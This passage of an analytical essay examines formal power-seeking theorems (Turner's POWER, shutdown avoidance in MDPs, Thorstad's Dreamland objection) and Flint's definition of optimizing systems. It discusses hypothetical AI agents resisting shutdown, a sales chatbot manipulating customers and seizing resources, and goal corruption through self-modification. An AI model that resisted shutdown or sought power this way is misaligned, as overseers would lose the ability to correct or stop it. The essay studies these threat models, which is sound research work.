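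ofer's example was a chatbot that sells things. Each state records all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written so far. Suppose that the customer closes the browser window and the chatbot's further messages still count as part of the text. Then every state has the same number of successors, and two different conversations never lead to the same state. The state graph is a regular tree. If the text can grow forever, every state is the root of an identical tree. Ignore the customer's replies, let the chatbot choose among *k* messages, and draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Writing *V*<sub>1</sub>, …, *V<sub>k</sub>* for the optimal values of the next states, we get

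$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max(V_1,\dots,V_k)\right],$$

which is the same number for every *s*. The theorems need finitely many states, so to apply them one has to give the text a maximum length. POWER then gets smaller as the text gets longer, but it is still equal for any two texts of the same length, so no message seeks more of it than another.

Turner agreed with ofer about POWER and concluded that nothing is instrumentally convergent in this model. ofer thought this conclusion had to be wrong for a capable enough chatbot, which might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that ofer had switched models halfway, from one containing only text to one containing the world.

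So ofer included the world in the decision process. The state gives the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, and the transition function follows the laws of physics, except that whatever text the agent picks appears somewhere on the planet. No computer on the planet runs the agent. If the state always reveals which texts the agent has picked so far, the graph is a regular tree again.

Turner answered that this is the same MDP as one in which the agent writes a string into slot *t* at time *t* and nothing else exists. The two models differ only in the names of their states, and renaming states can't change what most reward functions favour. If most reward functions favoured taking over the planet in the first model, most would also have to favour certain strings in the second, which he called absurd. ofer objected that people might notice something strange and try to stop it. Turner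 asked how they could interfere with the agent. They could shut down a bank computer that an earlier text had caused someone to hack, but the next text would still appear on time.

I think Turner is right about the definition, but less follows from it than one might hope. ofer was thinking of a particular reward function, the total amount the customer pays, and the best policy for it may well involve taking over the planet. The symmetry only guarantees that some other shuffle of the rewards gives the same rewards to harmless texts. Running a payment maximizer can therefore be very dangerous even in a world with no instrumental convergence in Turner's sense.

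### Counting the endings

A small tree shows how much the off state contributes. The agent writes two digits, each 0 or 1, one at a time, and the text then stays fixed. The four possible endings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every state has a different reward, and the agent maximizes its average reward, so only the endings matter. Each ending is best under an equal share of the shuffled rewards, so half of them favour starting with 0 and half favour starting with 1.

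If writing 0 first switches the agent off, a single off state replaces the endings 00 and 01, while 10 and 11 remain. In two thirds of the shuffles, the best of these three endings is reached by writing 1 first.

| Length of text | What follows a first 0 | Endings after 0 | Endings after 1 | Shuffles favouring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | more text | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 11 | more text | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |
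| 11 | off | 1 | 1,024 | 1024/1025 |

Enlarging the world doesn't change the majority in the symmetric tree, but with an off state it raises the majority from 67 percent to 99.9 percent. The agent is no cleverer in the fourth row than in the third, and its rewards are drawn the same way. The difference is that one event in the world now leads to a state where the agent's texts have no further effect. Shutdown avoidance enters the model only through this route from the environment to the agent, which is there because the modeller included it. The sales chatbot has such a route if the conversation ends when the customer leaves. An opening insult that drives every customer away is then a switch like the 0 above.

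Turner makes a related point about a universe in two halves that cannot affect each other, with a person in one half and an AI in the other. In that universe, an AI that chooses actions for their effects has no reason to seek power over the person. How dangerous power-seeking is therefore depends partly on how the environment connects the AI and the person.

Besides an off switch, the connection can be a resource that the agent uses up. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which the world consists of bits and every useful change requires energy. Scrambling a 1 yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one up. An agent that doesn't care about some region will scramble the bits there whenever it can use the energy to get something it values elsewhere. What this agent can do depends on how much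 energy it has. An MDP can express this dependence, but only by keeping the action available and making it fail when the energy has run out.

Turner's post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* concludes that if an agent can do trillions of things while it is running and hardly anything once it is off, nearly every shuffle makes survival optimal. In May 2023 he added a warning at the top that the post is correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that real policies are not optimal, and that a reward function is not a goal but mostly a way to update the network during training.

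The same post gives the example of a more precise sensor that splits every ending into two. The agent then has two ways of being off and 2,048 ways of being on, but the guaranteed share is still 1024/1025. One reader pointed out that splitting only the "off" endings or only the "on" endings would change the ratio, and Turner agreed.

### A much bigger way to be off

Splitting one side only is what Thorstad does with Dreamland, the network of harmless states that he puts in place of the single shutdown state. In the tree of length eleven, let a first 0 lead to *m* dream states, each one step from all the others, and let the agent stay in any of them for as long as it likes. The share of shuffles that favour writing 1 is now

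$$\frac{1024}{1024+m}.$$

With 1,024 dream states the vote is a tie. With 3,072 of them, three quarters of the shuffles favour going to Dreamland.

The agent must be able to stay in its current state, or Dreamland would contain no copy of an option like remaining in one room forever. It also needs at least as many actions as there are dream states, since it must be able to pick any dream state as its next state. An MDP has one action set for all states, so those thousands of actions also exist outside Dreamland, where most of them have the same effect as another action.

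Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues must either say that a clever agent would value all the dream states alike or accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In the second case, the threat they describe isn't durable, because designers can remove it by providing a Dreamland and teaching agents about it.

Accepting this is less of a problem than Thorstad suggests. A Dreamland would attract agents only if their rewards distinguished between dream states as sharply as between outcomes in the outside world. If an agent is indifferent between counting one sheep and counting another, all *m* dream states share one reward. When that reward is shuffled with the other 1,024, the share favouring 1 returns to 1024/1025. I wouldn't rely on Dreamland as a safety measure, but it works much better as an objection to the counting, because it shows that the result depends on which distinctions the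 reward function makes, and a rewardless MDP does not specify those distinctions.

### Does the modeller choose the answer?

Several people had already told Turner that his results depend on arbitrary modelling choices. A modeller who represents shutdown as one state could instead represent it as a million states that look alike to us, and then most reward functions would favour shutdown. In ofer's version, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state and POWER is equal everywhere.

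When engineers train a policy, they build a function that takes in observations, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and puts out actions, such as the numbers 1 to 10, sent to a set of motors. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it has just done, then the observation and action encodings, together with how the world behaves, determine the MDP. Turner once believed that the analyst could choose the MDP, but came to think this was wrong. The suggestion that death by the red ghost is really five googolplex different states is a claim about the encoding, which can be tested and is false for Pac-Man. Turner wrote that if it were true, optimal policies really would tend to die at once.

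Another commenter replied that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the interface. An encoding of Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Avoiding the ghost would then not count as seeking power. Turner answered that which interface an agent has is an empirical matter. The commenter had already noted that nobody would build the three-state version, because an agent that sees so little can't play well, and came to agree that the dynamics are a fact about the world once the interface is given.

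This reply answers the objection about the million hidden states. It does not answer the Dreamland example, because Thorstad proposes to build the extra states and let the agent see them, and in that case Turner's own theory predicts that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. The reply also implies that if a chatbot takes in the whole conversation so far and the conversation never ends, its MDP is the text tree, however much its words change the world outside. Turner accepted this, but added that it doesn't tell us what goals a trained system might pick up.

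ofer pressed further with what the two called an action logger. Take any environment and add to the state a record of every action so far, which affects nothing else. In the tree with an off state, the agent that has written 0 and gone off still "chooses" ten more symbols, because an agent in an MDP never stops choosing. The log records them. There are now 1,024 ways of being off, and the share favouring 1 drops from 1024/1025 to a half. Could a record that nobody reads really abolish instrumental convergence?

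Turner said that it does for most reward functions over the enlarged states. Those functions can reward particular log entries, so it is easy to find one that favours any given sequence of actions. If the rewards ignore the log, the original majority returns. ofer suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, few of which would mention the log. Turner wasn't convinced, because there are many simple ways to reward a log entry.

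They also disagreed about whether such logs exist. ofer pointed to a security camera in the robot's room, and to any deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present, at least where different actions have different effects. Turner answered that a camera records nothing about the choices of a robot that has been blown up, whereas the logger supernaturally goes on recording them. That seems right to me, because a destroyed robot makes no choices that physics could preserve. The logger can keep recording choices only because the agent in the MDP keeps acting after the robot is destroyed.

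Finer states can also make the theorems inapplicable without reversing their conclusions. ofer imagined a Pac-Man game in which one ghost moves at random. If the "game over" screen shows where every ghost was, no policy is guaranteed to reach any particular screen. The corollary about avoiding shutdown compares endings that the agent can reach with certainty, so it doesn't apply to this game.

### When the agent's own computer is down

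ofer had brought in the magical text to get around a question that neither of them answered. What does the transition function look like when the computer that runs the agent is down? Turner allowed that this complicates things and said he was fairly confident that POWER would adapt to a suitable model. In his reply about arbitrary modelling he also mentioned that a gamma ray might hit the computer running Pac-Man, and set such events aside as not worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy.

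That is reasonable for Pac-Man, but less so for a theorem about shutdown. Turner finds the MDP by looking at what the agent sees, what it does, and what it sees next. While the computer is down, the agent neither sees nor does anything, but *T*(*s*, *a*) must still be defined for every action.

Suppose that the operators restart the computer in the morning with the same program. The modeller can then skip the night and let *T* lead from the last thing the agent saw in the evening to the first thing it sees the next day. The recipe works, and being off is not a state at all. (If someone has rewritten the program overnight, the agent that wakes up follows a different policy, and *T* has no place to record that.)

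If nobody restarts an agent after it is shut down, it receives no further observations. The architecture doesn't determine how many off states there are or what distinguishes them, because the agent never sees any of them. Representing shutdown as a single terminal state, with its own reward that can be permuted with those of other states, is a convention added when defining the decision process.

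The convention matters even in the valley. Suppose the ball starts at 2 and the robot has a fourth action that switches it off for good. With one off state and rewards that all differ, seven eighths of the shuffles favour staying on, as before. But when the robot goes off, the ball still lies where the robot left it, so a more physically accurate model has seven off states, one for each position, and fourteen endings in all.

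| Off states | Shuffles that favour staying on for now | Shuffles that favour staying on for good |
|---|---|---|
| one | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| one for each position of the ball | 13/14 | 1/2 |

Switching off at once leads only to the ending "off, ball at 2", which is the best ending in one shuffle out of fourteen. In six others the best ending is also an off state, but the robot has to move the ball before it shuts down. So the extra detail strengthens the case that the robot will resist being switched off immediately, but the robot no longer resists forever in most shuffles.

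Turner's reply doesn't settle which row is correct, because everything the robot sees while it is running is the same in both models. The choice depends on what the rewards are about. If they depend only on where the ball lies, being on is worth the same as being off when the ball is in the same place. The robot then has a reason to stay on until it has moved the ball under six sevenths of the shuffles. It has no reason to stay on afterwards under any of them, unless a passer-by might kick the ball away, in which case a robot that is still on can push it back.

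## Optimization defined as convergence from a basin of attraction

In a model of the whole valley, the laws of physics determine what happens after a robot is switched off, so the model needs no special convention for that case. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization using models of this kind. It defines an *optimizing system* as a whole physical system that tends to move from a large set of configurations towards a much smaller one, despite disturbances along the way.

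### The definition in symbols

Flint gives his definition in words. To write it more exactly, let *X* be the set of all states, *f* the update rule, *T* a target set, *B* a basin and *P* a class of perturbations, where a perturbation *p* moves the system from *x* to *p*(*x*). The system optimizes for *T* if three conditions hold:

1. *T* is part of *B* and much smaller than *B*.
2. From every *x* in *B*, the sequence *x*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*f*(*x*)), … gets as close to *T* as one likes and stays that close.
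3. For every *x* in *B* and every *p* in *P*, the state *p*(*x*) is still in *B*.

The system therefore still approaches its target after any finite number of perturbations from *P*. This isn't guaranteed if the perturbations never stop. For example, a robot can't finish its job if somebody kicks the ball away at every step. Under constant random noise, some outside event can always push the state out of an attractor. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, a 2014 paper, therefore replaces the sharp distinction between attractor and basin with degrees of attractiveness.

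The target set *T* should contain only the states in *B* with the ball at the bottom. The ball can also be at the bottom when the robot's program has left and right reversed, and from there the robot will push the ball back out. Flint was unsure whether dynamical systems theory covers targets like this one, which fix some coordinates and leave the others open. A reviewer of the essay answered that it does, and that the target is then a surface in the state space instead of a point.

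*Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) defines attractors for systems with finitely many states and proves that every such system has at least one. If each state has a single successor, the system must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same loop. Since all these systems have attractors, an optimizing system is distinguished by having a small one with a large basin.

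When there are few enough states, a computer can find all the basins by following every state forward. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for policies trained to reach a goal square on a grid. For each square, it records which square the policy leads to next, then follows these links until a square repeats. Every square belongs to exactly one basin. Some basins lead to the goal, and others to a wrong square where the agent gets stuck or to a loop.

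### Computing the square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that searches for √2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate *x* and keeps moving it downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero at √2. The slope at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 each step replaces *x* with

$$x-0.05\cdot 4x(x^2-2)=1.4x-0.2x^3.$$

The estimate starts at 1.0 and goes to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410. Once it is close to √2 (about 1.414), each step removes roughly four fifths of the remaining error.

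Most programs crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrites a variable they are using. This program can recover, because its next step starts from whatever number is in memory, though how well it recovers depends on that number.

| Estimate overwritten with | Next three estimates | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675, 0.883, 1.099 | √2 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| −3 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
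| 3.4 | −3.101, 1.622, 1.417 | √2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −53,750 | grows without limit |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, where the slope is zero |

The basin is smaller than Flint claims. He writes that the initial estimate can be any number, and he puts every number the computer can represent into the basin. But 3 is outside the basin although 3.4 is inside it, so the basin isn't a single interval.

A smaller step size widens the basin but does not remove its edge. For a step size η, a positive estimate *x* jumps to the negative side when *x*² is greater than 2 + 1/(4η), and the estimates grow without limit when *x*² is greater than 2 + 1/(2η). At η = 0.05, these thresholds are at *x* ≈ 2.65 and *x* ≈ 3.46. Flint's code uses η = 0.001, which moves them to about 15.9 and 22.4. Small negative estimates still lead to −√2. This is consistent with Flint's statement elsewhere in the essay that every basin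 has an outer rim.

Most of Flint's claim would hold if the target set contained both roots. He allows a target set to have several members and a perturbation to change which one the system reaches. With a step of 0.05, the basin would then contain every number between −3.46 and 3.46, except 0 and isolated values such as √7 that lead exactly to 0. But someone who wanted the positive root would still get the negative one after an overwrite with 3.

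The estimate is also only one part of the computer's state, since memory holds the constant 2 and the step size as well. If the 2 is changed to a 3, the program converges to √3 just as fast. Changing the step size to 0.2 makes errors near √2 more than double at each step, so the estimate no longer settles there. For this reason, Flint insists that the states of the system are physical configurations of the whole computer. An analyst who considers only the number line studies a passive part of the system and leaves out what moves it.

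### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to measure an optimizing system. *Robustness* is how many dimensions one can disturb the system along without changing where it tends to go, and how large a disturbance it can absorb in each. *Duality* is how far the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is how easily a microscopic change can turn the system into an equally robust one with a different target.

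Flint's valley has no long grass, so a ball rolls to the bottom without help from any starting position and at various speeds, but a barrier will stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust and sees a continuous range of cases between the two systems.

| System | Target | Recovers from | Does not recover from |
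|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a smooth valley | ball at the bottom | a push | a barrier |
| Ball and robot | ball at the bottom | a push or a barrier | a flipped bit in critical code |
| Tree in fertile ground | tree at its maximum size | loss of a branch, or a cut at the base of the trunk | changes that leave no viable tree |
| Builders with materials and a blueprint | finished house | walls removed overnight | changes that leave no builders |

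The ranking of the first two rows is not obvious, because neither system survives everything the other does. A flipped sign could make the robot carry the ball uphill, when the ball would have rolled to the bottom without it. Calling one system more robust therefore requires some way to weigh robustness to barriers against robustness to flipped bits. Flint acknowledges that the robot brings new weaknesses but offers no such weighting. A commenter on the essay argued that any useful measure of a perturbation's size presupposes knowing which part does the optimizing, because flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change with an enormous effect.

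It is at least possible to measure robustness to a single type of disturbance. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, did this in Lenia, a simulated grid on which some patterns keep their shape as they travel. They hid a three-by-three block of cells from the update rule, tried the block at every point on the bodies of four such patterns, and mapped the outcomes. For one pattern, blocks along most of its front were fatal. Another never died, although some blocks made it change into a different shape or grow out of control. These maps show only part of each basin, since hiding cells can't produce every state from which a pattern would recover.

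Duality is high for a robot moving a vase. The robot can cope with a vase in the wrong place, but many small changes to the robot would disable it. Flint's example of very low duality is a tree. Its DNA can't be singled out as the part that does the optimizing, because every cell has a copy, altering a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection can't be singled out either, because it explains how the tree came to exist but isn't part of the patch of ground where the tree is growing.

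A commenter objected that duality is a poor way to recognize an AI. An AI that kept working after losing a server would be robust in both its parts, yet it would still be what steers the rest of the world. Flint agreed, and added that most current systems are dualistic because they rely on computing hardware that their surroundings rarely disturb.

Changing a few memory cells can send the vase robot to a different destination, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Where the change is made also matters, since a commenter pointed out that turning a thermostat's dial or making its sensor read a lower temperature can retarget it, but tampering with the heater can't. Turner and Tadepalli later built their theorems on a formal notion of retargetability.

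### Which part is the optimizer?

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a person's liver is optimizing for their income. Without a liver the person would earn nothing, so a definition that credits whatever makes the outcome possible might count the liver as an optimizer. Flint drops the question and treats the person and the economy together as an optimizing system, because the person overcomes many obstacles and their bank balance still goes up. The liver is necessary for this, but in general no part of such a system is *the* optimizer. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

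Filan replied that he does regard the liver as an optimizer, because it performs its own tasks reliably, but not as an optimizer of income. On this view, one can still ask whether a part is an optimizer, but the answer depends on the target. One can then ask whether any given part belongs to a smaller system that converges on something.

Another proposal in the comments is that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment produces an optimizing system for the task's target. This lets one compare an environment with and without a robot, but a liver still counts as solving the task of earning money, since adding one to a person who lacks it restores their tendency to earn money. Retargetability better distinguishes the brain from the liver. Small changes in a person's brain could make them pursue something other than money with equal skill, while small changes in the liver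 mostly make them ill. Flint suggests that perturbations that change the target but preserve the robustness may point to something like an agent. He doesn't make this a test for agents, and a thermostat's dial would pass such a test.

Flint's argument shows that an optimizing system need not contain a separate optimizer, but looking for one can still be useful. For the robot and the ball, which he considers highly dualistic, the question of which part is the optimizer has an approximate answer.

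### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

An earlier definition starts from the agent. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and asks how small a share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred. Taking the logarithm gives the answer in bits:

$$\text{optimization power}(x)=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as }x}$$

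Suppose the robot prefers the ball to be as close to the bottom as possible. If the ball ends at 0, only one of the seven positions is at least as good, so the score is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the ball ends at 1, three positions are at least as good, so the score is about 1.2 bits.

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the outcome. If a passer-by drops the ball at the bottom, the score is again 2.8 bits, although one in seven such drops would do as well by luck. Flint asks what would have happened from other starting points and after a disturbance. In a valley with long grass and no robot, a ball that someone moves away from the bottom stays away, so the valley is not an optimizing system for getting the ball to the bottom.

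One drawback of Flint's definition is that it only sorts states into target and non-target, so being one step from the target doesn't count by itself. Another is that some goals have no final state. A commenter gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible, since there is always a higher speed to aim for. Flint had already encountered this problem with the earner's bank balance, which has no upper limit.

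Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states and asking whether the system keeps moving up the ranking. Flint worried that every system would then count as optimizing, because one can invent a ranking that makes whatever happens an improvement. A reader replied with the example of a rock in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock, it stays where it was put, so only a ranking that treats all its positions alike would fit. Flint conceded the case and came to think that a definition using rankings was possible if somebody could measure how tightly a ranking constrains the system's future, but he had no such measure.

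### Bottle caps and satellites

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a small fraction of all its possible arrangements. Filan used this example to argue against definitions that would count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes this case because the water only stays where it is. If a molecule gets outside, nothing brings it back, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set.

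A commenter objected that Flint had got this result by choosing the basin himself. She imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually hit the cap and enter the bottle, so this system has a large basin. Her example is sound, but it supports the definition if one reads *B* as the set of *all* states that lead to *T*. The analyst then chooses only the target, and the physics of the cap determines the basin, so the system meets the definition with the one-way cap but not with an ordinary one.

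Billiard balls in motion also don't meet the definition, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, and there is no small set of arrangements to which they return. A satellite doesn't meet it because, after a nudge, it follows a new orbit close to the old one and doesn't tend to return. Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop of states on which a system settles. His earlier judgment that a satellite is not an optimizing system is right for an idealized satellite, because neighbouring orbits don't settle onto the original.

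Drag from the thin upper atmosphere slows real satellites. As the same commenter observed, a satellite in low orbit therefore tends towards becoming burnt debris on the ground, just as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. If the satellite has rockets that correct its course, it tends towards its assigned orbit instead, and the drag is a disturbance. Whether a satellite is an optimizing system depends on which target is specified and what is counted as part of the system.

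### Is the perturbation clause redundant?

The reviewer who explained partial targets also argued that Flint's words "despite perturbations" are redundant. By the definition of a basin, a system that is still inside it after a perturbation will reach the target, while a system pushed outside no longer tends toward the target.

That is correct when *P* means "whatever leaves the state in *B*". If the disturbances are specified independently, for example as a passer-by moving the ball up to two positions, the third condition has content because it can be false. Suppose the robot's battery has run down while the ball lies at the bottom. The state is in the target set and will stay there if nobody touches the ball, but if someone moves the ball, the robot does nothing. So the third condition belongs in the definition as a claim about particular disturbances, which must be listed for "robust"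 to have a definite meaning.

### Dummy dimensions

The basin has to be much larger than the target set, and one can try to create this difference artificially by adding bits to a system. For example, one could start with any system that never changes and add ten bits that the update rule always resets to zero. Each original state then has 1,024 versions, all of which lead to the version with ten zeros. This makes the target set 1,024 times smaller than the basin, although the system does nothing of interest. Adding more bits can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

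The trick resembles the action log that ofer added to an MDP. The commenter who raised the objection suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the system, but expected people to still disagree about which description that was.

Flint's requirement that configurations be physical helps to some extent, because an analyst can't add ten bits that don't exist. But a real program that clears a 64-bit register reduces 2⁶⁴ possible contents to one, and nobody would call it a powerful optimizer. The ratio of basin to target is therefore a poor measure of how hard a task is. Analysts can still use the definition to identify the target a system returns to, since that doesn't require the ratio.

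### Metal bars and other dull attractors

A metal bar heated at one end is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. If the bar is left alone, its temperature evens out. If somebody warms the other end halfway through, it still evens out, but at a higher temperature. States with uniform temperature are a tiny part of all the possible temperature distributions, and the bar approaches them from nearly any distribution that doesn't vaporize it.

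Flint accepted a similar example, a black hole that draws in the matter around it. He acknowledged that his definition is not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, a page by a research group looking for a formal definition, also counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class of optimizers.

Philosophers have worked on this difficulty for decades. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls it the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions and returns when something deflects it, so it passes the usual tests for having a goal. Bedau argues that requiring more complexity, such as two independent restoring forces, doesn't solve the problem, because a magnet under a steel pendulum adds a second restoring force but obviously no goal. He finds that each of several further conditions either lets in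 some pendulum or excludes a real case, such as the way kidneys and muscles regulate the water in a mammal's blood. He proposes that the behaviour of a goal-directed system has to be good for something or someone, so a marble in a bowl could qualify if it were part of an animal's organ of balance.

The reviewer of Flint's essay argued that its definition leaves out learning. In his view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a bar or a ball works in only one kind of world. He wrote that without this condition, a theory of "optimization risk" would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although the three need quite different remedies. Flint had placed optimizing systems between AI services in general and goal-directed agents, and his example for that middle category was a tree. The reviewer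 asked for an example of an AI that optimizes without being an agent.

These objections show that the definition doesn't pick out agents, which Flint concedes. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer danger from the definition alone. A cooling bar and a capable robot both satisfy it, so any conclusion about resources or resistance to shutdown has to rest on some property that the robot has and the bar lacks.

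### Entropy in a closed system

Flint originally describes an optimizing system as physically closed, which conflicts with physics if taken literally. Suppose a closed system has finitely many microscopic states and *f* never sends two different states to the same state, as reversible laws require. Then *f* only shuffles the states, so each one lies on a loop. If a state's future eventually stays inside *T*, its whole loop must be inside *T*, including the state itself. The basin therefore can't be larger than the target set, so the first condition fails for every such system.

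A commenter made the point with a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil. The atoms have far more possible arrangements as a grown mushroom and waste heat than as the original soil and spores, so the supposed target is the larger set when counted by arrangements of atoms.

Flint offers two refinements to deal with the fact that every closed system eventually runs down. One can assume an outside source of power, or consider the system only up to a fixed time. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path. But a time limit doesn't answer the mushroom objection. After any number of steps, reversible laws take a thousand microscopic states to a thousand different ones, so a target set that contains them all has at least a thousand members.

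An outside power source helps a system converge because it lets the system export entropy. It also helps to measure the sets of starting and final states only by the variables one cares about. For example, a ball may start at any of seven positions and end at one, while its lost energy warms the ground in countless ways that nobody tracks. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) explains that when many starting states lead to one end, the entropy of the part being described has to fall, so something must carry entropy out of it. Samengo concludes that whether a physical system has a goal depends on where an observer draws the limits of the agent.

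With that change the definition works for ordinary machines and organisms, but it becomes less independent of the observer. Flint hoped to avoid dividing the world into an agent and an environment, but even without separating the robot from the ball, one still has to choose which variables count. For example, Flint says the universe is at most a very weak optimizing system, because nearly all its microscopic configurations already have close to maximum entropy. Someone who classified configurations by visible features such as stars and galaxies might judge the same process differently.

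### Solvers that take one step

Gradient descent moves towards its answer in many small steps. An algebraic solver could instead solve 4*x*(*x*² − 2) = 0 and pick √2 from the three solutions. A commenter considered this optimization too, and objected that it has no series of improving estimates to disturb and that the original problem, "find the *x* that minimizes this function", does not involve time.

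Another reader replied that a computer running the solver still passes through a sequence of physical states, with a beginning and an end. That gives the run a starting state, and the solver will write √2 to the output cell whatever the cell contained before. But if someone alters an intermediate result during the run, or changes the output cell afterwards, nothing corrects the error. Under Flint's definition, the run therefore counts as only weak optimization, even though its answer is as good as the one from gradient descent.

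This exclusion is reasonable if the purpose is to find systems that resist interference, but it leaves a gap if the purpose is to find everything that produces highly optimized results. The same commenter noted that a program can solve its subproblems iteratively and then combine the answers in a single calculation. The parts that converge then have different targets from the program as a whole, so knowing those targets would not reveal what the whole program is for.

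### Goals that need a supply of energy

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen also uses attractors, but he counts only *far-from-equilibrium* attractors as goals. As in Flint's account, the system compensates for disturbances within the basin, but it can stay at the attractor only while energy flows through the system. He argues that this explains the classical signs of a goal, such as reaching the same end from different starting points and persisting despite obstacles.

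In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can use the same wind to zigzag against it. They also don't count a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a pit as goal-directed, because it needs no active intervention to stay there.

Heylighen's condition excludes the metal bar, the marble in a bowl and the ball that has no robot. It includes the tree, which dies without light and water. Heylighen's research centre, CLEA, also counts thermostats and hearts as goal-directed. The robot and ball together are harder to classify, because a ball at the bottom of a valley is at equilibrium whether or not a robot put it there, but a charged and working robot is not. They therefore qualify if the condition applies to their whole state, but may not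 if it applies only to the ball's position, which is the part that defines the target.

Cool and colleagues object that the condition also excludes the patterns in Lenia, which have no energy variable. They had placed the four patterns in ten environments with hidden regions, starting each in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. A pattern made large turns only after a long and distorted recovery, which suggests that it had come close to the edge of its basin. Cool and colleagues would rather put balls, Lenia patterns and organisms on one scale according to the shape of their basins. Heylighen could answer that a simulation has energy only if its author includes it, but then his test applies to the computer rather than the pattern.

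The condition may also be too weak for Bedau's purposes. One of his pendulums hangs in a chamber without gravity, and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall pulls it back to its resting place. This pendulum returns only while energy flows, so it seems to have a far-from-equilibrium attractor, but Bedau denies that it has a goal.

More recent accounts add requirements. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) attributes goals only to far-from-equilibrium systems that gather reliable information about their surroundings and use it to control their own survival. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can return to an attractor that keeps it alive and still lack a rich form of agency, because it only restores what it has lost and doesn't anticipate anything. The paper also distinguishes a goal that a designer assigns to a machine from an organism's goal of continuing to exist. The robot in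 the valley has only an assigned goal, since somebody else decided where the ball should go.

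## Self-modification and damage to the agent

The robot's assigned goal is stored in its memory, so anything that alters the memory can change the goal. Suppose a strong magnet overwrites the program with one that pushes the ball up to the nearest rim, or to the right if the ball starts at the bottom. The seven-state MDP does not represent this event. A modeller can leave it out, as Turner did with the gamma ray that might hit the computer running Pac-Man, but then they cannot use the model to predict whether the robot would avoid the magnet. Otherwise, the modeller can write the effects of the damage into the transition function or record the damage as another feature of the state, although the obvious way of recording it gives the wrong answer.

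### Credit for work the robot will not do

Adding one variable that records whether the program is intact gives fourteen states, seven positions with the old program and seven with the new one. The reward is still 1 whenever the ball is at the bottom, the discount rate is 0.9, and pushes always work.

The state "ball at 1, program rewritten" has an optimal value of 9, because some policy collects 9 from there by pushing left and then waiting. The rewritten robot will push right and collect 0. The optimal value is therefore 9 higher than the reward the robot will collect.

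The error can change what the robot does. Suppose the ball is at 3, where the magnet would pull it to 1 in one step but overwrite the program. Pushing the ball down normally is worth 7.29. Using the magnet has an optimal value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot uses it, and the new program pushes the ball straight back up to the rim.

POWER has the same problem because it is an average of optimal values. If rewards depend only on the ball's position, the intact robot and the rewritten one have the same POWER.

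The repair is to value each state by the policy that the robot will actually follow there. Let *m*′ be the program in memory after action *a*, and π<sub>*m*′</sub> the policy it produces. If no further rewrites occur, the action is worth

$$Q(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{\pi_{m'}}(s')\right],$$

where *R* is still the original reward. (If the program can change again, the calculation has to follow each later program in turn.) The magnet is now worth 0, and the robot leaves it alone.

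By definition no policy collects more of the original reward than the optimal one:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s)\le V_R^*(s)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and state }s.$$

A rewrite that changes only the program cannot help a robot whose program is already optimal. With the ball at 1, keeping the program is worth 9 and replacing it is worth at most 9. The two are equal only if the new program scores as well on the old reward.

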